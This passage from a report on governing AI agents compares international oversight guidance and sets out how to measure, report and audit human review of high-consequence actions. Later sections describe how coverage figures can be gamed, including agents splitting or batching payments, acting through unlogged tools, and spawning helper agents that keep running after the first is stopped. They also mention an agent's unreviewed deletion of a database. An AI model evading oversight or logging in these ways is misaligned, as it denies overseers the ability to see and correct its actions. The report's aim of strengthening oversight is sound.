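Nannini and colleagues would also set the level of oversight for each individual action rather than each type of action. For example, an agent that uses a credit-scoring model should refer an applicant to a person if the score is close to the cut-off, where a wrong decision is more likely. They concede that no existing system does everything this would require.

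Gardhouse and colleagues give another reason to doubt that a stop button is enough. An automatic shutdown works only if somebody has anticipated the events that should trigger it, and a rollback needs a safe earlier state, which may not exist after an irreversible action. That favors reviewing irreversible actions beforehand, when a person can still prevent the harm.

### Guidance from Singapore, Australia and the Partnership on AI

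Guidance written specifically for agents pays more attention to the consequences of individual actions.

The Singapore Consensus of July 2026, which had more than 100 contributors, includes a companion report on managing the risks of agents. The report recommends that humans make decisions at defined points, calibrated to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority had already published a governance framework for agentic AI, which calls on organisations to decide which actions need human approval. The framework lists four triggers for approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and boundaries that users set themselves, such as a spending limit.

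Australia's Digital Transformation Agency released its *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government* in June 2026. Government agencies that explore, develop or use agentic AI are expected to apply it. *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, published in 2025 by the non-profit Partnership on AI, recommends checks before an action, during it and across sequences of actions, after which the system should stop, ask a person or try again with a revised plan.

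The worked example shows how much these texts differ. In week A, 60 payments, deletions and mass messages went ahead without human review.

| Text | Legal status | Would those 60 actions conflict with it? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Law, for high-risk systems only | Only if the system is high-risk and the remaining risk to people is unacceptable |
| Singapore Consensus | Expert guidance | Probably, unless another form of oversight suited their risk |
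| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Government guidance | Yes, for any that were irreversible or high-stakes |
| Australian standard | Expected practice for government agencies | Not necessarily, if staff were able to intervene |
| Partnership on AI paper | Recommendations | Not necessarily, if software checked them properly |

In Australia, a criterion on the Digital Transformation Agency's *Whole of AI lifecycle* page requires agencies to maintain oversight with a human either "in the loop" or "on the loop". "On the loop" means that the agent runs by itself while a person watches and intervenes when needed. The criterion also lists measures, including "enabling human intervention processes for irreversible or high-risk actions". An agency could enable such a process but rarely use it, so the process could cover almost no irreversible actions. It is also unclear whether every listed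 measure is compulsory, because the criteria before and after this one introduce their lists with "This may include", but its list has no introduction.

The Singapore Consensus also accepts forms of oversight that don't count towards coverage as defined here, such as approving actions in batches, monitoring a running agent and using AI to help with oversight. It suggests that companies can relax approval requirements as an agent shows that it is reliable, and recommends using data on the agent's performance to decide. This makes separate figures for each class more important, because opening 9,000 files without a mistake doesn't show that an agent can be trusted with payments.

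### Records that nobody has to count

Several of these texts call for records that would let an organisation calculate coverage. Under the Australian standard, records should be auditable and trace accountability back to agents' actions. Nannini and colleagues go further in their reading of the AI Act, arguing that a provider can show that oversight took place only if it records, for each action, who was notified, what that person decided and why, and what happened next. Without such records, it can show only that it designed a system for oversight.

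If the company in week A had kept such records, it would have had 80 entries for its high-consequence actions, 20 of them with a person's decision made before the action took effect. Someone could count these in minutes. But the oversight provisions in these texts don't require anyone to do so, let alone to send the result to a regulator or a customer. (An Australian agency should also check the standard's separate criteria on approvals and monitoring, which add detail.)

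*Article 14 at runtime*, a post on a forum hosted by the European Commission, argues that Article 14 requires a company to record a decision and a reason for every consequential action, so totals or a dashboard of monthly averages wouldn't be enough. The post is not a Commission position, and it promotes an open-source tool that produces such records. But its central point is sound, because a monthly coverage figure of 95% doesn't show why a particular deletion went ahead.

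A commenter, Remy Wehrung, objected that regulators don't supervise banks by reviewing every employee's keystrokes. He thought it more important to ask why anyone had given an agent permission to read, export and delete the same data. Henri Sirkkavaara replied that banks do score every transaction automatically, and send only a small fraction to people. This answers the objection about keystrokes, since a company can log all 10,000 actions and have people review 80. Wehrung's question about permissions remains open, because reviewing actions, however many, doesn't explain why the agent was given that access.

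### The dispute over mandatory approval

Anthropic argues that it is too early to mandate particular ways for people to interact with agents. In its view, a rule that people must approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It would focus instead on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. Its main evidence is that experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer actions one by one but interrupt the agent more often.

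That evidence comes overwhelmingly from software engineering. Anthropic points out that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test and compare it before releasing it. Where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it, people may move away from step-by-step approval more slowly or differently. Anthropic also sells agents, and compulsory approvals would make them less convenient to use.

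Others, such as Surapani and colleagues, want a person to approve every payment, deletion and deployment. A regulator could accept much of both positions. At half a minute each, approving all 10,000 actions in the worked example would take 83 hours a week, while approving the 80 high-consequence ones would take 40 minutes. Anthropic's objection is strong against a rule that requires approval for every action, but weak against one that covers only high-consequence actions. Elsewhere, the company recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Microsoft argued similarly, in its response to a US government consultation, that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a human reviewer.

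Anthropic's test is whether a person is in a position to intervene, which also leads to review beforehand when an action is fast and irreversible. Watching was not enough for Jer Crane at PocketOS to be able to stop the deletion. The system would have had to hold the deletion until he had looked at it, or delay its effects.

Holding an action for approval needn't stop the agent's other work. Nannini and colleagues propose that software track which of the agent's planned steps depend on the held action and let the rest continue. While one supplier payment awaits approval, for example, the agent can keep reconciling other accounts, and only the steps that need the payment's result have to wait. Once somebody approves the payment, the software checks those steps again, because the account balance may have changed.

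A rule that lists action types is easy to enforce, but it treats a $5 refund like a $50,000 transfer. A rule based on risk avoids this but leaves the company to assess its own risk, and a company that finds approvals expensive has a reason to assess it as low. Gardhouse and colleagues note that oversight can be costly and can undermine the main attraction of agents, their ability to work on their own. This gives regulators a reason not to leave the choice of oversight entirely to the market.

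People also disagree about whether software may take the place of a human reviewer. A law that required human approval for an action would still require a person even if a classifier like the one in Claude Code's auto mode was better at spotting mistakes. And if reviewers miss most harmful requests, compulsory approval may mainly change who gets the blame. Nannini and colleagues cite the legal scholar Fink's warning that the human overseer can become a "liability sponge" for failures they had no realistic chance of preventing.

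### What a duty to report would add

A regulator could instead require companies to report, for each consequence class, how many actions their agents proposed and how many a person reviewed in time to stop them. Companies could then design the review themselves. One might show a prompt before every payment, while another might hold payments for an hour so an employee can check them and cancel any that are wrong. If each company's agents proposed 80 high-consequence actions and a person reviewed all of them in time, both companies would report 80 out of 80.

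Such reports would help settle the dispute over mandates. If regulators received coverage figures and incident records, they could see whether companies that review more payments lose less money to mistaken ones. The comparison would be imperfect, because companies with riskier agents may also review more, but today regulators would struggle to make it at all.

Under a reporting duty, the regulator would still need to define the top class and what counts as human review, or companies would differ on whether to count automatic approvals. The duty could also become a mandate in practice. A company embarrassed by 25% coverage could add a prompt to every payment and let its staff click through them. Its coverage would rise to 100% without anyone catching more mistakes, so the regulator should also ask for the detection rate.

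Reporting also comes too late to stop a particular payment. A regulator would have good reason to require control in advance over actions that could cause severe and permanent harm, and could use the reported figures to check whether companies had complied.

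## Writing the report: figures, uncertainty and safeguards against gaming

A report on human oversight needs a table with a row for each consequence class. The columns should show how many actions people reviewed, how well they spotted mistakes, and what went wrong anyway. Zhu and Cai similarly argue that an evaluation of oversight should measure detection, the quality of interventions, time, mental effort and recovery, not just whether an approval step exists.

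The table below is such a report for weeks A and B of the worked example. The numbers in the columns marked † are invented for illustration, on the assumption that a classifier checks every write and every high-consequence action but lets reads through. Four planted errors a week are too few for a weekly detection rate, so each rate covers the 13 weeks up to that week. Weeks A and B are half a year apart, so these periods don't overlap.

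| Week and class | Actions | Human review | Software check only† | Planted errors stopped† | Harmful outcomes† | Fully undone† |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: reads | 9,000 | 7,200 (80%) | 0 | Not tested | 0 | 0 |
| A: reversible writes | 920 | 644 (70%) | 276 (30%) | Not tested | 9 | 9 |
| A: high-consequence actions | 80 | 20 (25%) | 60 (75%) | 16 of 52 (31%) | 2 | 1 |
| A: all actions (plain average) | 10,000 | 7,864 (78.6%) | 336 (3.4%) | | 11 | 10 |
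| B: reads | 9,000 | 900 (10%) | 0 | Not tested | 0 | 0 |
| B: reversible writes | 920 | 460 (50%) | 460 (50%) | Not tested | 12 | 12 |
| B: high-consequence actions | 80 | 80 (100%) | 0 | 31 of 52 (60%) | 0 | 0 |
| B: all actions (plain average) | 10,000 | 1,440 (14.4%) | 460 (4.6%) | | 12 | 12 |

Week A included one high-consequence mistake that nobody could fully undo, whereas all 12 harmful outcomes in week B were faulty edits that somebody corrected. The two rows for all actions again make week B look worse, and so does the rise in harmful outcomes from 11 to 12.

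The column for harmful outcomes is the hardest to fill in. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking how far AI companies have automated their own research. For one, a company records whether a person reviewed each piece of the AI's work, what defects it had, how severe they were and when somebody found them. The company then reports the share of defective work for each level of review. Chan and colleagues expect this metric to take the most effort of those they suggest companies use to track oversight.

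The date of discovery matters because some harm takes months to appear. Week A's zero for reads means nobody has yet traced any harm to a read. If a thief uses a password leaked through one of those reads in the spring, the company should change the zero to a one.

Separate defect rates for reviewed and unreviewed actions can also mislead. If a company sends its most suspicious payments to a person for review, the reviewed payments may have a higher defect rate than the rest even though review helps.

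### Why each percentage needs its count

Suppose two companies both report 100% coverage of the top class for a year. At one, the class grows from 80 actions a week to 240 because the agent now handles payments for more departments. If one in 100 of these actions is harmful and reviewers stop 60% of the harmful ones, the number of harmful actions that get through rises from about one every three weeks to about one a week. This assumes reviewers stay as alert with three times as many requests.

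At the other company, the class shrinks from 80 actions a week to 20. The company may have removed the agent's permission to delete live databases, which would make everyone safer, or it may have moved 60 payments into a lower class that nobody reviews. A reader who sees only "100%" wouldn't know to ask which happened.

### How much one week can show

If the log is complete, people reviewed exactly 25% of the high-consequence actions in week A, so this figure is not an estimate. An auditor checking a rule that a person must approve every such action needs only the count of unreviewed actions, which shows 60 breaches.

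A customer deciding whether to trust the company has a different question, which is how often its people review such actions in general. For that purpose the 80 actions are a sample, and the true long-run rate may be higher or lower than 25%. The Wilson interval gives a plausible range:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share (0.25), n is the number of actions (80), and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The result is 16.8% to 35.5%.

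The simpler formula in most textbooks, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives a similar answer for week A but fails near 0% and 100%. For week B it gives a range from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that 80 reviews are enough to prove the company would never miss one. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, found that a larger sample doesn't reliably solve this. When the true rate is 0.5%, the textbook's 95% interval contains it 94.5% of the time with 591 observations but only 79.2% with 592.

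For samples of up to 40, Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a very similar one. For larger samples, they prefer a shortcut that gives almost the same result. At 95% confidence, it amounts to adding two successes and two failures to the data and then using the textbook formula. For example, 20 successes out of 80 become 22 out of 84, which gives a range of 16.8% to 35.6%.

In week B, the company reviewed all 80 high-consequence actions, but it might still miss some in the long run. If it misses a share u, the chance of reviewing 80 in a row is (1 − u)^80. This chance is 5% when u is 3.7%, so the data are compatible with a long-run miss rate of up to about 3.7% (a one-sided 95% bound).

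Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) wrote *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* for surgeons, who might read a report of no complications as proof of no risk. If an event has not happened in n cases, and n is above 30, they recommend 3 ÷ n as an approximate upper limit on its rate.

The same caution applies to the harmful outcomes in the table. Week B had none among its 80 high-consequence actions, but that doesn't rule out a rate as high as one in 27. A year of such weeks, with 4,160 actions and no harm, would lower the limit to about one in 1,400. The fall from two harmful outcomes in week A to none in week B isn't good evidence of improvement either. If both weeks were equally dangerous, two harmful outcomes would both occur in week A a quarter of the time. The detection rates are better evidence, because their 95% intervals, 20% to 44% and 46% to 72%, don't overlap.

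All these intervals assume that the actions are independent, and often they aren't. Suppose the 80 actions in week A came in eight batches of ten, and reviewers looked at every action in two batches and none in the other six. The company then has eight observations, not 80, and the Wilson interval widens to between 7% and 59%.

### When only labelling error is left

A report on last week's actions has no sampling error if the log covers every action. Sampling error is also negligible in a very large sample. Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of tool calls were irreversible comes from nearly a million calls, so chance alone would move it by less than 0.02 percentage points.

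A larger sample doesn't lower the rate of labelling errors. If Claude had wrongly labelled 0.4% of the reversible calls as irreversible, about half of the calls counted in the 0.8% would be mistakes, and a sample ten times as large would contain the same proportion of them. Labelling errors could also more than double week A's reported coverage of the top class, as in the earlier example. A company with a complete log should therefore focus on checking labels and publish the results beside its coverage, because a narrow confidence interval alone would make the coverage figure look more accurate than it is.

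### Sampling more heavily from rare classes

An auditor sometimes can't tell from the log whether a person really reviewed an action, and has to look at what was on the reviewer's screen. At three minutes each, checking all 10,000 actions in week A would take 500 hours. Checking 400 would take 20 hours, but a simple random sample of that size would contain only about three high-consequence actions.

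The auditor can instead check all 80 high-consequence actions and 160 from each of the other classes. To estimate the plain average, the auditor then gives each checked action a weight equal to the number of actions it stands for. If the samples happen to match the true rates, the results look like this:

| Class | Actions | Checked | Found to have had review | Each checked action stands for | Estimated reviews |
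|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads | 9,000 | 160 | 128 | 56.25 | 7,200 |
| Reversible writes | 920 | 160 | 112 | 5.75 | 644 |
| High-consequence actions | 80 | 80 | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| All actions | 10,000 | 400 | 260 | | 7,864 |

Without the weights, the auditor would report that people had reviewed 65% of all actions (260 of 400), because the sample contains far too many payments and deletions. With the weights, the estimate is 78.6%. Its margin of error is about six percentage points, compared with four for a simple random sample of the same size, but the auditor knows the coverage of the top class exactly, provided the labels are right.

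When each sampled action has a large weight, a single unexpected finding is hard to interpret. If one of the 160 sampled reads exposed patients' records, the estimate for the whole log is about 56 such reads, but the true number could plausibly be from about 10 to 310. The auditor should then search the whole log for reads of those records instead of relying on the estimate.

### How coverage can rise without more review

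Suppose that 40 of the 60 unreviewed high-consequence actions in week A were payments to suppliers. The company could report a much better figure by treating these payments differently:

| What happens to the 40 payments | Reported coverage of the top class |
|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 25% (20 of 80) |
| The company moves them to a lower class | 50% (20 of 40) |
| The agent splits each into parts too small for the top class | 50% (20 of 40) |
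| The agent sends all 40 as one batch | 49% (20 of 41) |
| Software approves them, and the company counts this as human review | 75% (60 of 80) |
| The agent makes them with a tool that the log omits | 50% (20 of 40) |

In every row, people looked at the same 20 actions. The change need not be deliberate, since a new version of an agent might batch payments because that is faster.

A company can raise its reported coverage of the top class by moving actions to a lower one. The top class then shrinks, a lower class grows by the same number, and the number of reviews stays the same. To prevent this, the company should publish its class rules with the date of each change, and restate its past figures under the new rules. If coverage was 25% under the old rules and the company now reports 50%, the restated earlier figure would also be 50%, and readers would see that only the rules had changed.

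Some reclassifications are justified. For example, Railway introduced a delay that made deletions easier to undo. If a company restates its old figures using the new classifications, it can reclassify such actions without appearing to have improved its reviewing.

Splitting or bundling payments sharply changes their number but not the total paid. After splitting, many payments may fall just below the threshold for the top consequence class. The company should report dollars and records affected alongside the number of actions, and use running totals to catch split payments. It should count each payment in a batch separately. One click on a batch of 40 should count as 40 reviews only if the reviewer checked every recipient and amount.

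**Counting automatic approvals as human** raises coverage without raising the reviewers' hours. If a company claims that the 7,864 reviews in week A were human, but its reviewers worked 20 hours in total, they averaged about nine seconds per review. Approvals made at three in the morning, or from an account not assigned to a specific person, are also suspicious.

A report can guard against gaming by counting an approval only if the log names the person who gave it and shows when they saw the request and when they answered. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that an agent should resume a paused action only on "an explicit, recorded decision", which rules out standing permissions.

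Even a named approval may be weak evidence of oversight. Chan and colleagues warn that human approval can be perfunctory, and that exceptions to a company's written rules may be easy to obtain. They also point out that one company may call a quick glance "human review" while another uses the term for a detailed audit. Each report should therefore define what it means by "human review".

**Leaving out unlogged tools.** Actions taken through unlogged tools don't appear in the log, so evidence of them has to come from other sources, such as bank statements, the email server or the database's own records. Suppose the bank lists 58 payments by the agent in week B, but the company's log has only 50. If nobody reviewed the missing eight, adding them to the top class lowers its coverage from 100% to 91% (80 of 88).

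This comparison works only if the bank's records distinguish the agent's payments from everyone else's. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends giving each agent its own identity, linked to a named owner, instead of letting it use an employee's credentials or a shared account. It also describes agents that start other agents to help them. These helpers may keep running unnoticed after the company stops the first agent, so a log of the first agent's actions could miss theirs.

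### Outside audit of a sample

Chan and colleagues note that companies would collect most of their proposed metrics themselves, which makes the figures hard to verify. They suggest that independent third parties corroborate the results, or that companies hire outside organisations to collect the data in a standard way. Details too sensitive to publish could go only to auditors or certain government officials.

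An outside audit of the class labels can be small. If the company had labelled its 40 supplier payments as reversible writes, adding them to the 920 real ones, a random sample of 100 from the resulting 960 would have a 99% chance of including at least one payment. The auditor has to draw the sample, because a company that chose it could leave the payments out. It is also worth drawing a second sample from the bank statement and looking for each payment in the log, because sampling the log can't reveal payments that are missing from it.

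Xu and colleagues, who estimated the losses that agents could cause, had experts audit the labels on 300 records of agents' work. The experts accepted 295 unchanged. That is a good result for estimating total losses, but with an error rate of 1.7%, the records wrongly assigned to a rare class could outnumber those that belong there, as in the earlier labelling example. The word "accepted" also suggests that the experts saw each label before judging it, which makes agreement more likely.

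### Reading a trend

A company that publishes the table every quarter might report these weekly averages for its top class:

| | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-consequence actions | 80 | 120 | 200 | 320 |
| Human review | 80 (100%) | 108 (90%) | 150 (75%) | 192 (60%) |
| No human review | 0 | 12 | 50 | 128 |

Since the first quarter, the number of high-consequence actions that nobody reviews has risen from zero to 128 a week. The company could still truthfully announce that its people review more than twice as many high-consequence actions as they did then. When volume rises and coverage falls, more harmful actions will probably get through, unless something else has taken over the reviewers' work.

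Software may have done so. Suppose again that one in 100 of these actions is harmful and that reviewers stop 60% of the harmful ones they see. This is what the company should expect:

| | Harmful actions that get through each week | As a share of all high-consequence actions |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter 1 | 0.3 | 0.40% |
| Quarter 4, no software check | 2.0 | 0.64% |
| Quarter 4, software stops 90% of harmful actions that people don't see | 0.9 | 0.28% |

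The report should say that each action is safer with the software than it was in the first quarter, and also that total harm has still nearly tripled because the agent does four times as much. The 90% figure has to come from planted errors, as the reviewers' rate does, because installing a classifier doesn't show that it works.

Easier reversal can also make up for less review. If many of the 128 actions are deletions, and the company now holds each deletion for 48 hours and has tested its backups, a mistake will do less harm. The evidence would be successful restore tests and a higher share of harmful outcomes fully undone. But delaying deletions doesn't make payments to outsiders easier to reverse, so the company should show which kinds of action make up the 128.

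Chan and colleagues call the difference between how much oversight is needed and how much is achieved the "oversight gap". The need for oversight can fall if the agent becomes more reliable, and a company may well cite this to justify reviewing less, but the claim takes a lot of data to support. Under the 3 ÷ n rule, a company would need about 3,000 high-consequence actions with no harm to show that fewer than one in 1,000 are harmful. Even at the fourth quarter's pace, that would take more than nine weeks.

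Rising coverage doesn't always improve oversight, because more requests can tire the reviewer, as in Turan's simulation. A reader should check whether the detection rate fell as coverage rose. A rise in recorded harm may mean only that the company has become better at finding it.

A trend can also come from a change in who uses the agent. Anthropic found that Claude Code's longest stretches of uninterrupted work nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. It suggested that the later decline may have come partly from the number of users doubling and from people returning from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work. Neither would mean that anyone had started supervising the agent more closely. A company that extends its agent to new departments should therefore report the old and new departments separately for a few months.

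A company can measure coverage and harmful outcomes only after the agent has acted. It can give earlier warning by publishing what Chan and colleagues call a permission list, which sets out what an AI system may do and how much human approval each type of action needs. If the company stops requiring approval for refunds, the list changes the same day, while the effect on coverage appears in the next report.

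When agents produce more requests than reviewers can handle carefully, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends slowing the agents down, pausing the less important ones or adding reviewers. The extra work may be small for the top class. Reviewing the remaining 128 actions in the fourth quarter, at half a minute each, would take about an hour a week.
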